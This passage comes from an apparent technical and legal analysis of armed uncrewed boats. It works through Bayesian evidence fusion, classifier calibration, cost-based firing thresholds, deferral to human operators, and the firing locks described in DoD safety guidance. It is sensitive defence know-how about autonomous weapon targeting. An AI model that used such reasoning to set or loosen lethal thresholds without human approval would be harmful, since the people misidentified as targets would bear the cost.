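The multiplying and weighting in this process follow Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, 1 vessel in 100 in an area is hostile, and a sensor flags 95% of hostile vessels and 2% of all others. A flag from that sensor raises the probability that a vessel is hostile from 1% to about 32%.

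Suppose 100 of 10,000 vessels are hostile, and the sensor flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless vessels. A flagged vessel then has a 95 in 293 chance of being hostile, or about 32%. Most flags are false because harmless vessels far outnumber hostile ones.

The same sum is quicker with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

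The likelihood ratio is the chance that a hostile vessel is flagged divided by the chance that a harmless one is, here 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. Before any flag, the odds that a vessel is hostile are 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 47.5/99, or 0.48, which is a probability of 32%. A second, independent flag with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, to 22.8, or about 96%. In the population of 10,000, about 90 hostile vessels and 4 harmless ones would get two flags.

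The answer depends heavily on how common hostile vessels are:

| Share of vessels that are hostile | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% |

The sensor is identical in all three cases, but with the gate at 0.95, two flags would open it only in the first two.

Someone has to supply that starting figure, since no sensor measures it, and it can change overnight when a fishing season opens. If planners enter 1 in 10 for waters where the truth is 1 in 1,000, the system will report a probability of 84% after one flag when the correct probability is under 5%, and the onboard self-tests would not catch the error. A careful design would limit how far the starting figure can move the result, or require the sensor evidence to pass a test of its own.

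### Evidence counted twice

The 96% holds only if the flags are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one sensor on a harmless boat makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Two cameras on one mast rarely meet that condition, because a bow that resembles a patrol boat's in one camera's image will probably resemble it in the other's.

The next table keeps the example at 1 hostile vessel in 100 and assumes that the second sensor still flags 95% of the hostile vessels that the first one flagged. Only how often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarms varies.

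| False alarms that the second sensor repeats | True probability after two flags |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 96% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 34% |

In the last row, the second flag adds almost nothing to the original 32%. Software that assumes independence would report 96% in every row, so the 0.95 gate would open even though an overlap of only 10% puts the true figure well below that threshold.

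The 2009 edition of STANAG 4162 has a chapter on options for fusing sources that depend on each other. Accounting for that dependence requires a trial of the camera and the radar on the same vessels, because separate tests give each sensor's error rate but not how often both are wrong together.

Successive frames from one camera are an extreme case of dependent evidence. At 30 frames a second, three flags arrive in a tenth of a second, and multiplying them as if they were independent would give 99.9%. But the boat has barely moved, so the later frames mostly repeat any error in the first. A sounder rule would count a run of frames as one piece of evidence until the view changes, for instance when the boat turns side-on.

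Shared reports can cause the same error across a fleet. If a drone sends its identification to two USVs and each passes it on, a third may receive what look like two independent identifications. The software cannot detect that both came from one camera unless each report records its source.

### Why a classifier's score is not yet a probability

Bodenmüller's system feeds its image recogniser's scores directly into the fusion process, on the grounds that they already form a probability distribution over vessel types. The scores do add up to 1, but any set of positive numbers can be scaled to do that, so this alone does not show that identifications scored at 0.95 are correct 95% of the time.

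The match between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration. Testers measure it by grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many the software got right. Suppose that 1,000 test pictures received scores averaging 0.96 and the software identified 820 of them correctly (invented figures). Its success rate was 82%, so a gate that relied on the uncorrected scores would open too often. If the gap is consistent, engineers can correct it by rescaling the scores using a separate set of test pictures.

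Testers need many cases to show that high confidence scores can be trusted. Even if the system makes no mistakes, they need about 60 independent cases to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. Three hundred frames of one boat do not count as 300 cases because they are not independent. Good test sets are hard to assemble because real hostile vessels are rare in peacetime, and pictures of a navy's own boats playing the enemy may differ from pictures of hostile vessels.

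Even a calibrated score depends on the mix of vessels in the test. Suppose half the vessels in a classifier's training and test pictures were hostile, and a score of 0.95 was right 95% of the time. The odds of a vessel being hostile were even before the classifier scored it and 19 to 1 after, so the evidence multiplied the odds by 19. In waters where 1 vessel in 100 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

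Bayes' rule can make this correction, but only if the software is given the training mix and removes its effect before applying the local one. Otherwise, the result may reflect both mixes. Bodenmüller describes no such step for the image recogniser. The step would be unnecessary if the training pictures contained each type equally often, but collections of ship pictures seldom do.

### Unfamiliar vessels, changed conditions and disguise

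A basic classifier has no output for an object unlike anything in its training images. It gives each category a raw score, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The usual conversion turns raw scores of 8, 3 and 2 into about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.002. The 0.99 reflects how far the leading category's raw score is above the others, so it can appear even if no category fits the object.

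If a classifier's list contains only patrol boats, trawlers and tugs, a pilot launch that looks more like a patrol boat than like the other two may receive a score of 0.99 for "patrol boat". Designers can add an "other" category or a check on how closely the image resembles the training data. Both help, but an "other" category trained on yachts and ferries may still miss a launch with a military-looking cabin.

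*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of autonomous weapons published from 2013 to 2023 and describes recognition software as "brittle", meaning it can fail on tasks only slightly different from those it was designed for. Recognition has improved a great deal since much of that literature appeared, so the review is a poor guide to how often current systems fail. There is still reason to test on unfamiliar vessels, because higher accuracy on known types does not by itself show how the software will score unknown ones.

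Calibration can fail even for familiar vessels when conditions change. In another invented example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time when it gives a score of 0.95 in clear weather is right only 80% of the time at that score in haze. The correction that engineers worked out on clear images would then be wrong for hazy ones.

The 2026 ship tests in haze and fog measured how well software found vessels, but this does not show whether its confidence figures were well calibrated. Average precision, the usual measure in such tests, depends on the order in which the software ranks its detections, not on the confidence figures themselves, so the score would stay the same if every figure rose but the order did not change. A detector can therefore do well on a standard benchmark and still be badly overconfident. A useful test for a gate would count how often the software was wrong when its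 confidence was high enough to pass, with separate counts for fog, darkness, glare and unfamiliar vessel types.

The detector gave a small boat in the dark a confidence of only 0.72, as a designer would want. But one scene is not enough to show that confidence always falls as the image gets worse, or that detections scored at 0.72 are correct 72% of the time.

Disguise is harder to allow for, because the opponent chooses which evidence the sensors receive. Suppose hostile crews make their boats look like local fishing craft, and the sensor from the earlier example now flags 30% of them instead of 95%. The chance that an unflagged vessel is hostile rises from about 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 140. The software will keep using the old figures until someone notices the change. An opponent could also make a harmless vessel look threatening to draw fire onto it.

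A good disguise also makes the sensors less independent of each other. A boat that looks like a trawler and broadcasts a trawler's name misleads both the camera and the AIS receiver, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Movement is harder to fake for long if the boat has to reach its target, which is why the 2026 proposal would compare a vessel's appearance with its motion. But harmless boats also move oddly at times, so a mismatch is a better reason to investigate further than to fire.

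### The recognition claims for Ukraine's Sea Baby

The best-known public claim of this kind concerns the Sea Baby, an armed USV that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) operates. The SBU unveiled new versions on 22 October 2025. SBU Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said the boats have AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting systems, according to Euronews (2025) and an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

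Other outlets described the equipment more modestly. Dee's *Ukraine unveils new generation of Sea Baby USVs* cites the SBU as saying the machine-gun version has an "auto-capture and target recognition system". Militarnyi's *SSU Presents New Generation of Sea Baby Naval Drones* refers to automatic target acquisition and recognition. The Kyiv Independent's *SBU reveals next-gen Sea Baby naval drones* mentions an automatic aiming system.

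The terms "automatic aiming", "target recognition" and "friend-or-foe targeting" describe different abilities. Aiming need not involve any recognition. Recognition could mean sorting objects by type. Friend-or-foe targeting implies judging allegiance, which is a much stronger claim and the one supported by the least detail.

The SBU supplied the statements and the video, so the several outlets that carried the story do not independently confirm it. They also disagree about the gun's calibre, which Dee gives as 14.5 mm and Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* gives as 12.7 mm. Naval News calls the mount remote-controlled, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, describes the boats as remotely piloted. Remotely controlled boats could still use recognition software, which might simply draw a box around a contact and suggest a label to the pilot.

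The SBU showed journalists one version of the boat with a multiple-rocket launcher and another with a stabilised machine-gun turret. The demonstration is good evidence that the weapons exist and fit on the boat, but little evidence of how well the system tells friend from foe. A convincing trial would put friendly, hostile and civilian vessels in front of the system, in varied weather, and count its mistakes. Lukashevych's reported statement includes no error rate and no indication of whether the software relies on pictures, coded replies or both.

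The claim is still plausible in a limited form. Near a Russian naval base in wartime, hostile vessels make up a far larger share of the traffic than off a busy commercial port, and some classes of warship in the Black Sea belong only to Russia. In that setting, software that recognises vessel types could often identify allegiance correctly.

A classifier would do worse with equipment that both sides use. In December 2024 the SBU released footage of gun-armed Sea Babies firing at Russian patrol boats and Mi-8 helicopters. Ukraine also flies the Mi-8, so correctly classifying a helicopter as an Mi-8 would not have established which side it belonged to.

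## Where the firing threshold is set

In the earlier example, the probability that a vessel was hostile rose to 96% after two independent flags. Whether that is high enough to fire depends on how much harm would result from firing on a vessel that is not a lawful target, compared with holding fire on one that is and letting an attack through.

### The cost of each mistake

Call the harm of a wrongful shot F and the harm of a wrongly withheld shot M, and let *p* be the probability that the contact is a lawful target. A shot is wrongful with probability 1 − *p*, so firing costs (1 − *p*)F on average. Holding fire costs *p*M on average. Firing does less harm only when (1 − *p*)F is smaller than *p*M, which rearranges to

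*p* > F / (F + M)

Suppose planners judge a wrongful shot to be 99 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one (an invented ratio). The firing threshold is then 0.99. If the probability that the other vessel is hostile is 96%, and M is the harm of wrongly withholding a shot, firing has an expected harm of 0.04 × 99M, or 3.96M, while holding fire has an expected harm of 0.96M. The boat should hold fire even though the other vessel is very probably hostile. Elkan (2001) gives a civilian parallel in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

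The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so planners don't have to express either one in money. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.90, a ratio of 19 gives 0.95 and a ratio of 999 gives 0.999. Setting the gate at 0.95, as in the earlier examples, therefore implies that a wrongful shot is 19 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one, even if the designers didn't intend that.

Elkan warns against measuring the two harms from different starting points. A planner might count the loss of a guarded ship as a harm of holding fire, then count the same ship's survival as a benefit of firing. This counts the loss, M, twice and lowers the threshold from 0.99 to about 0.98.

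Schmitt and Schauss reach nearly the same formula from the law of war. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the chance of achieving it, and compare the result with the harm to civilians multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a shot is equally likely to hit whoever is aboard, this reduces to the rule above, except that it also includes the chance that destroying the target would bring the benefit the attacker wants. If sinking the boat had only a 50% chance of stopping the attack, M would halve and the threshold would rise from 0.99 to 0.995. They insist that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, because commanders can't put exact figures on most of its terms.

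### Trading false shots against missed threats

A system with any threshold above zero will miss some threats and, if the threshold ever permits fire, risk some false shots. The next table gives the total harm, in units of M, for a well-calibrated system that meets 1,000 hostile vessels and many more harmless ones over a long series of patrols. The figures are invented.

| Threshold | False shots | Missed threats | Total harm if F = 9M | Total harm if F = 99M |
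|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 | 132 | 420 | 3,300 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 212 | 320 | 1,400 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 305 | 350 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 501 | 510 | 600 |
| Never fire | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Plotting false shots against missed threats gives an error curve, and changing the threshold only moves the system along it. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 stops 196 more attackers and causes 4 more false shots, a ratio of 49 to 1. This reduces total harm only if a false shot is less than 49 times as bad as a missed threat. The least harmful threshold in the table is 0.90 if a false shot is 9 times as bad and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad, as the formula predicts.

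A limit on the overall error rate would give a different answer. At a threshold of 0.95, the system fires 700 times and is wrong 5 times, an error rate of 0.7%, which would meet a limit of 1%. But 4 of those 5 mistakes come from the 200 vessels that scored between 0.95 and 0.99, an error rate of 2% for that group. With F at 99M, firing on those vessels does more harm than good. The overall rate hides this because only 1 of the other 500 firings is a mistake.

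Better sensors or software can move the whole curve, so that the weapon misses fewer threats for the same number of false shots. Results from other fields show how much this matters. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a small game-playing model with a threshold of 0.9 could decide 90.8% of cases alone, and it agreed with the model it learned from on 98.4% of them. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) applied the same idea to hospital records, where the software was right only 35% of the time without a gate. A threshold of 0.8 raised its accuracy to 93% but left it only 3% of the cases to decide, so a weapon with similar software would almost never fire.

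A gate also can't make up for software that is poor at the task. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested gates on software that recognises human activities. On one set of recordings, the software was wrong 36.5% of the time overall and 19.9% of the time in the tenth of cases where it was most confident. On a harder set, where it was right less than half the time, the gate made no difference once they had removed half the video frames. They tried seven ways of computing uncertainty and found that the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of method.

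### Holding fire, moving closer or asking a person

When a USV's software is uncertain about a contact, it can defer the choice between firing and ignoring it. Computer scientists call this a reject option because the software leaves the case unclassified. Chow worked out the best rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for a yes-or-no question in which both errors are equally bad. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the software answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

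With a weapon, the two errors are not equally bad, so the middle band is lopsided. Let W be the loss from taking another look, including the time it takes, and assume for simplicity that the look identifies the contact correctly. Firing at once makes sense only if (1 − *p*)F is less than W, and dismissing the contact makes sense only if *p*M is less than W. In the table, F stays at 99M.

| Cost of a further look | Dismiss below | Fire above |
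|---|---|---|
| 0.1M | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 0.5M | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| 0.99M | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The firing threshold rises to 0.999 when taking another look carries little risk. As the contact gets closer, delay becomes more dangerous, and the band of confidence in which the system keeps looking narrows until it disappears at 0.99. The formula F/(F + M) is therefore right only at the last moment, when further observation is no longer useful. A designer who applies it from the start of an encounter will set the threshold too low.

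Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use two thresholds in the same way and send the cases between them to human reviewers. In their simulations, the returns from more review diminish until it adds very little. A USV that referred every fishing boat to its operator would also use up the operator's attention, though how well operators judge under pressure is a separate problem.

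The best response depends on the kind of doubt. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Moving closer can settle whether a dim shape is a tug or a patrol boat, but it may not help with a type of vessel the software has never seen, because a sharper picture can make the software more confident in the wrong category.

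A confidence threshold is also bad at detecting unfamiliar situations. Gaus and colleagues found that their uncertainty scores did little better than chance at flagging unfamiliar activities. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) used a separate test for unfamiliarity. They trained a simulated car that requested instructions from a human teacher when it was unsure or when its situation was too far from any it had been taught. They set the distance limit at three times the average gap between training examples.

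Chernova and Veloso's simulator paused while the car waited for an answer, but events at sea would continue while an armed boat waited. Their car also kept reading its sensors as it waited, and it acted alone if its confidence rose past the threshold before the teacher replied. On a weapon, that feature would allow the system to fire without the permission it had requested. Under approval control, the gun must not fire until a person approves, however high the system's confidence rises.

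The fallback has to be safe too. In a simulation by Gaus and colleagues, collisions rose substantially when the robot drove straight on instead of waiting whenever it was unsure. A USV that holds fire but keeps heading towards the contact could likewise start the fight its owners wanted to avoid.

### Why one number is not enough

Chernova and Veloso describe three ways a single fixed threshold fails. It can be too strict where categories are easy to tell apart, so the system keeps requesting help with cases it can already classify. It can be too lax where categories overlap. Because some categories vary more than others, a threshold that suits one can also leave much of another classed as uncertain.

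In an experiment that trained a car to drive, researchers compared the best single threshold found by hand with a set of thresholds that the software calculated from its own past mistakes. With the single threshold, the car needed 1,008 demonstrations from the teacher and still spent 3.8% of its time in contact with other cars. With the calculated thresholds, it needed 504 demonstrations and spent 1.9% of its time in contact. Contact time fell to zero only when the teacher corrected each mistake after it happened, which would be too late for a wrongful shot.

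An armed vessel has a further reason to vary its threshold, because F and M change from one encounter to the next. Elkan allows for this, noting that the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. At sea, at least four things alter the ratio:

- The target class affects who would die in a mistake. A contact that might be a ferry calls for a higher threshold than one that might be an empty target barge.
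- The area affects both harms. A firing line across a fishing ground raises F even if the identification is just as good.
- The weapon matters because a large warhead endangers more bystanders than a short burst from a gun, while an operator may be able to divert some missiles after launch.
- The mission affects M, which is much larger when the boat is guarding a crowded ship than when it is watching an empty stretch of water.

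Lawyers disagree about how far these factors should change the threshold. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, that borrows the graded standards of American search law. Attacking military equipment would require reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects that normally have a civilian use would require probable cause, and attacking civilians taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, which ordinarily means "more likely than not" in law. That last standard puts the threshold just above one half, which under the cost formula implies that a wrongful shot is barely worse than a withheld one.

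Adil Haque, another law professor whose work they discuss, wants the required certainty to rise quickly as the target's military value falls, because killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. He also requires the evidence to have enough weight to justify any belief at all. That condition is worth adding to a confidence gate, because a score of 0.99 from one glimpse through haze rests on much less evidence than the same score after ten minutes of clear tracking.

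Governments already vary how much certainty they require by place. For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" about the target and about the safety of non-combatants, a stricter standard than the usual reasonable certainty.

Some limits should not depend on confidence. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes software that repairs faults in car chargers. It acts alone at a confidence of 0.90 or more, tells an operator between 0.85 and 0.90, and waits for approval between 0.70 and 0.85. But it may never touch high-voltage switches or emergency stops by itself, however confident it is. The equivalent on a USV would be a ban on firing at a marked hospital ship or outside the permitted area.

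Who changes the thresholds also matters. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) explores a hypothetical weapon that sets its own weights for protecting its own side and avoiding excessive harm, then determines whether to fire. A system that can adjust those weights in effect sets its own cost ratio. The arrangement would be more accountable if people approved a fixed set of thresholds before the mission and the software only looked up which one applied.

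### Time above the threshold

A brief spike in confidence should not open a gate. As an invented example, suppose a harmless boat has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold each time the software takes a fresh view, and the software takes 60 views in ten minutes. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. If the gate opens only after three high scores in a row, the chance drops to about 1 in 17,000.

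The improvement is much smaller if the views are not independent, as with successive frames from one camera. Taking three views ten seconds apart also takes 20 seconds, during which a boat at 30 knots covers about 300 m.

Designers must also decide what happens if confidence falls after firing starts. Engineers often set a lower threshold for continuing an action than for starting it. A thermostat does this to avoid switching a heater on and off every few seconds. The method works well for keeping a camera pointed at a contact, but with a gun, a system cleared to start firing at 0.99 could continue at 0.97, on evidence that would not have justified the first shot.

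The cost formula usually gives a higher threshold after the first burst. Once that burst has damaged the other boat's engine, the boat is less of a threat and M falls. If M drops to a tenth of its earlier value, a threshold of 0.99 rises to about 0.999. Smoke may also hide the target, or its crew may be trying to surrender. It is safer to stop firing as soon as any condition lapses and to require a new identification before the next burst.

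### When 99% means 95%

These calculations assume that the confidence figures are accurate. If a system reports 99% but is right only 95% of the time, it makes five errors in every 100 shots instead of one. With F at 99M and true confidence at 95%, the expected loss is 4.95M for firing and 0.95M for holding, so the gate allows a shot it should block.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Elkan suggests that if software gives probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in the right order, testers can ignore the stated values and find by experiment which score corresponds to the true probability they want. For example, if they want 99% and vessels scored at 0.998 turn out to be lawful targets 99%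 of the time, they should set the gate at 0.998.

This remedy needs a lot of test data. It takes about 300 error-free cases to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A navy can easily set the threshold at 0.999 yet have no practical way of showing that the actual error rate is that low.

### The argument from an empty vessel

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), that armed robots can act conservatively when identification is uncertain because they don't need to protect themselves. By this reasoning, a USV that waits too long to fire may sink, but without putting a crew at risk.

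Removing the crew lowers M and so raises the threshold. If F is 99 units of harm and the loss of an empty boat is 1, the threshold is 0.99. If the boat had a crew and its loss counted as 10, the threshold would be about 0.91. Because losing an empty boat does less harm, its threshold can allow more missed threats in return for fewer wrongful shots.

The argument is strongest for cheap boats. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) explains that officials use "attritability" to mean that losing equipment is acceptable for the sake of a broader objective. Baker also notes that military uncrewed craft cost from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. A navy would not give up a large missile carrier as readily as a small patrol boat.

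If the uncrewed boat is guarding a ship with people aboard, M should include the risk to their lives, but only the part added by this boat holding fire. If the ship's own defences would stop nine attackers out of ten, a loss of 10 units shrinks to 1, and the threshold returns to 0.99.

An enemy might also capture a boat that hesitates. In August 2022 an Iranian support ship took an American Saildrone USV in tow in the Gulf, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022). Days later an Iranian warship seized two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to the command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022). Those two were unarmed. Losing an armed boat would be worse, because the captor would gain its weapon and perhaps its software. But a patrol ship and a helicopter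 responded to the first incident, so a boat need not rely on its own gun to prevent capture. *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* also questions whether an attack on an uncrewed system always counts as an armed attack, and raises the issue of how much force a state may use in reply.

The most serious objection to waiting is that a boat that holds fire until it is certain may be destroyed before it can shoot, and an opponent who knows this can use the delay to get close. Several cheap boats that cover one another reduce this risk, but a lone boat guarding a narrow channel has no such cover. The lack of a crew is therefore a good reason to wait longer on most peacetime patrols, but a weaker one in open war. A navy can also remove the crew without raising the threshold.

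### Can a ratio or a probability settle the matter?

Every firing threshold implies a ratio between wrongful shots and missed threats, even if nobody states it. A 0.95 gate implies a ratio of one wrongful shot to 19 missed threats, and a commander who would never accept that ratio can see that the gate does not match their judgment. Many people will object that nobody can weigh lives against each other in a single ratio. Schmitt and Schauss recount that some of the diplomats who negotiated the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions raised a similar worry about comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. But leaving the ratio unstated does not remove the comparison, and it makes the comparison harder to challenge.

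That answer justifies working out the ratio, but it doesn't show that any particular ratio is right. It also doesn't address the claim that some acts are wrong no matter what they would prevent. Fixed prohibitions fit that claim better than a very large F, because a large enough M can outweigh any finite F.

Another objection is that a probability cannot stand in for a legal judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that generalised target profiles trigger an autonomous weapon's strikes, so its user cannot determine in advance exactly who will be hit. The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, although states accept that some doubt may remain. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target. A confidence score of 0.99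 would not remove the duty to check again if there were time.

The best reply is Sari's (2026) argument in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection has several stages, in which legal and operational criteria gradually narrow the list of candidates, so even a truly autonomous weapon does not carry out all of it. On this view, the probability is needed only for a factual question that people have already framed. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that critics often hold autonomous weapons to a different standard from the one the law sets for distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets.

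Sari's reply works well for a declared enemy's warship. People can decide before the mission that such ships are lawful targets, and the software then has to recognise one and check that it has not surrendered. The reply works much less well for an unknown motorboat racing towards an anchorage, because the legal question is then whether the boat shows hostile intent, and nobody can answer that before the boat appears.

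## How a shoot-lock blocks the weapon

A confidence score above the firing threshold lets the software proceed, but it doesn't fire the gun. A remotely fired gun or missile launcher needs an electric current to work the trigger or ignite the rocket motor, and designers add several locks that can block this current even when the score is high enough. Each lock tests something the score leaves out, such as whether the gun is pointing at the vessel's own mast.

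The fullest public guidance on these locks is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air. Its 36 short rules are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its engineering reasons and get approval from the official who accepts the risk. The guide therefore shows what American safety engineers consider good practice, but not which locks any particular boat has.

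### From software permission to firing current

Suppose the guard boat from the earlier example estimates that the probability of an approaching boat being hostile is above its threshold. The table lists hypothetical locks, based on the guide's principles, that would still apply. An "open" lock permits fire, unlike an open switch in an electrical circuit, which stops the current.

| Lock | What opens it | What closes it | If power or software fails |
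|---|---|---|---|
| Software permission | Confidence above the threshold and fresh sensor data | Either one lapses | A timer withdraws permission when the software stops responding |
| Area and time limits | Vessel and target inside the permitted area during the permitted period | Either leaves, or time runs out | The lock stays shut without a reliable position and clock |
| Target authorisation | A valid message that names this target | Expiry, cancellation or loss of the track | A restart erases the permission |
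| Safe-and-arm switch | A valid arm command | A safe command, an abort or a detected fault | A spring returns the switch to safe |
| Firing arc | The gun points in a clear direction | The gun turns towards a blocked direction | A metal stop still limits the gun, and the circuit stays off |
| Fire command | A separate valid message after the arm command | Cancellation or expiry | No message means no current |

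A weapon in its safe state cannot fire even if a fire command reaches it. The Department of Defense recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible, and keeping the firing circuit disconnected from the vessel's power until someone intends to fire. Otherwise, a short circuit could set off a missile, or a false radar image could make a defensive weapon fire at nothing.

The switch should need power to stay in the armed position, so that the gun can't fire if the battery dies. A switch that stayed in its last commanded position would be more dangerous, because a boat that lost power while armed would still be armed when the power came back. The guide also recommends that a system always start or restart in a confirmed safe state with its weapons disabled.

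Software can also freeze while the power stays on. Engineers commonly guard against this with a watchdog timer, a circuit that the software has to reset several times a second. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and cuts the firing circuit.

Missiles also have a safe-and-arm device in the warhead's fuze, which typically arms the warhead only after it senses the launch and the missile has travelled a safe distance. The device protects the launching vessel and the people who handle the missile, but it does not protect a wrongly chosen target.

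**Arm and fire commands.** The guide calls for at least two independent messages in the right order, each triggered by a separate action by whoever controls the vessel, so that one corrupted message or accidental button press cannot fire the weapon. Each weapon should also respond only to messages carrying its own identifier, so that a command meant for one launcher cannot fire the one beside it.

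The guide adds that "both messages should not originate within" the launching vehicle. This could mean that neither message may come from the vehicle, or only that at least one must come from outside it. Either way, a USV whose own software both armed and fired the gun would not comply. But another rule in the guide lets software consent to weapon release if an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand, and gives launching the mission as an example of authorisation to fire.

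The two passages are hard to reconcile for a lone vessel out of radio contact. An operator could satisfy the looser reading by sending the arm message before the boat left radio range, but the boat would then sail with an armed gun, contrary to the advice to arm late.

**Blocked firing arcs.** A gun on a small boat can hit the boat's own mast or a friendly vessel alongside. Designers can prevent this with a metal stop that limits how far the gun turns, or with a software limit on its angles. The metal stop works without power, but it protects only things that stay in the same place relative to the gun.

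The guide gives the example of a vehicle that used the wrong no-fire area and shot into its own structure. It also gives the example of a self-defence weapon that opened fire just after its own side had launched another weapon, and the two weapons collided. To prevent the second accident, the blocked arc must change from moment to moment. A heavy machine-gun bullet can travel more than 6 km, so the blocked arc may also need to include a ferry far behind the target, if the sensors can detect it.

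**Area and time limits.** If no person approves or supervises an autonomous function, the guide recommends that simple, predictable software keep it within set limits of time and space. These limits depend on accurate positions. In an invented example, a target that appears to be 50 m inside the boundary may be outside it if its position could be wrong by 100 m. A careful design would move the boundary inward by the likely error.

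The guide recommends that permission to attack a selected target expire after a time suited to the mission. Suppose an operator authorises fire on one track for 60 seconds (an illustrative figure). The software loses the track after 20 seconds and picks up a boat nearby 15 seconds later. The permission has 25 seconds left, but it should not pass to the new track, which may be a different boat.

Delayed messages cause a similar problem. A fire order delayed by 40 seconds may reach the boat after the target has turned away, so the guide suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. The guide also describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before its link drops, and recommends that the drone and its weapons go to a planned state when the link returns.

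### Every condition at the same moment

All the conditions have to hold at the moment of firing and throughout the burst. The locks work like a row of switches along one wire, where opening any switch stops the current. This is stricter than checking the conditions one at a time, because software that did so might find the line of fire clear, confirm the authorisation three seconds later and fire two seconds after that, by which time a fishing boat could have crossed in front of the gun.

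Losing any one of them should return the weapon to safe and keep it there. If the thermal camera dropped out for two seconds and the gun resumed firing by itself when the picture came back, the operator might never notice the gap. Requiring a new arm command forces someone to look again, but the delay could matter under attack.

The strict version works poorly for firing arcs, because a boat's roll may carry the gun into and out of a blocked direction every few seconds. A designer might let the arc lock interrupt the current without disarming the weapon. This exception is reasonable if the interruption lasts a second or two and every other condition still holds.

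The Department of Defense defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for what the system is doing and where. By that definition, an armed weapon is in a safe state while it engages a target, but not while a crew is transporting it. After a fault, the safe state for the gun is usually one in which the firing circuit has no power. The safe state for the whole boat is less obvious, because a boat that can't fire can still endanger shipping. The guide describes an uncrewed craft whose steering cable snapped. Its preset safe state left it spinning until it ran out of fuel.

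A lock on the vessel cannot stop a bullet once it has been fired, and a missile can be stopped after launch only if it accepts an abort command.

### Keeping the learning software away from the trigger

The guide recommends keeping weapon-release circuits out of AI control and running safety software separately from everything else. It also recommends a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or a simple program reviews what the complex software plans to do and can block it. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

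On a USV, the network might propose a target and a bearing. A short program on another processor would then check whether the bearing falls within a blocked arc and whether the authorisation has expired. The guide cites ASTM F3269-17, a standard for uncrewed aircraft that follows this pattern. In that standard, a trusted monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a simple recovery function if the complex one exceeds its limits.

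The short program cannot tell a trawler from a patrol boat, so it relies on the network's identification. A confident misidentification can therefore pass every lock that tests something other than identity. An operator who looks at the picture before authorising fire may catch the mistake. Without that check, the locks mainly limit where, when and how often the system can fire at the wrong target.

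### Three locks and one shared fault

Suppose a weapon has three locks, and each fails on one in every 1,000 demands (an invented rate). A demand is the engineering term for an occasion when a lock should block a shot. If the failures are independent, all three locks fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a billion.

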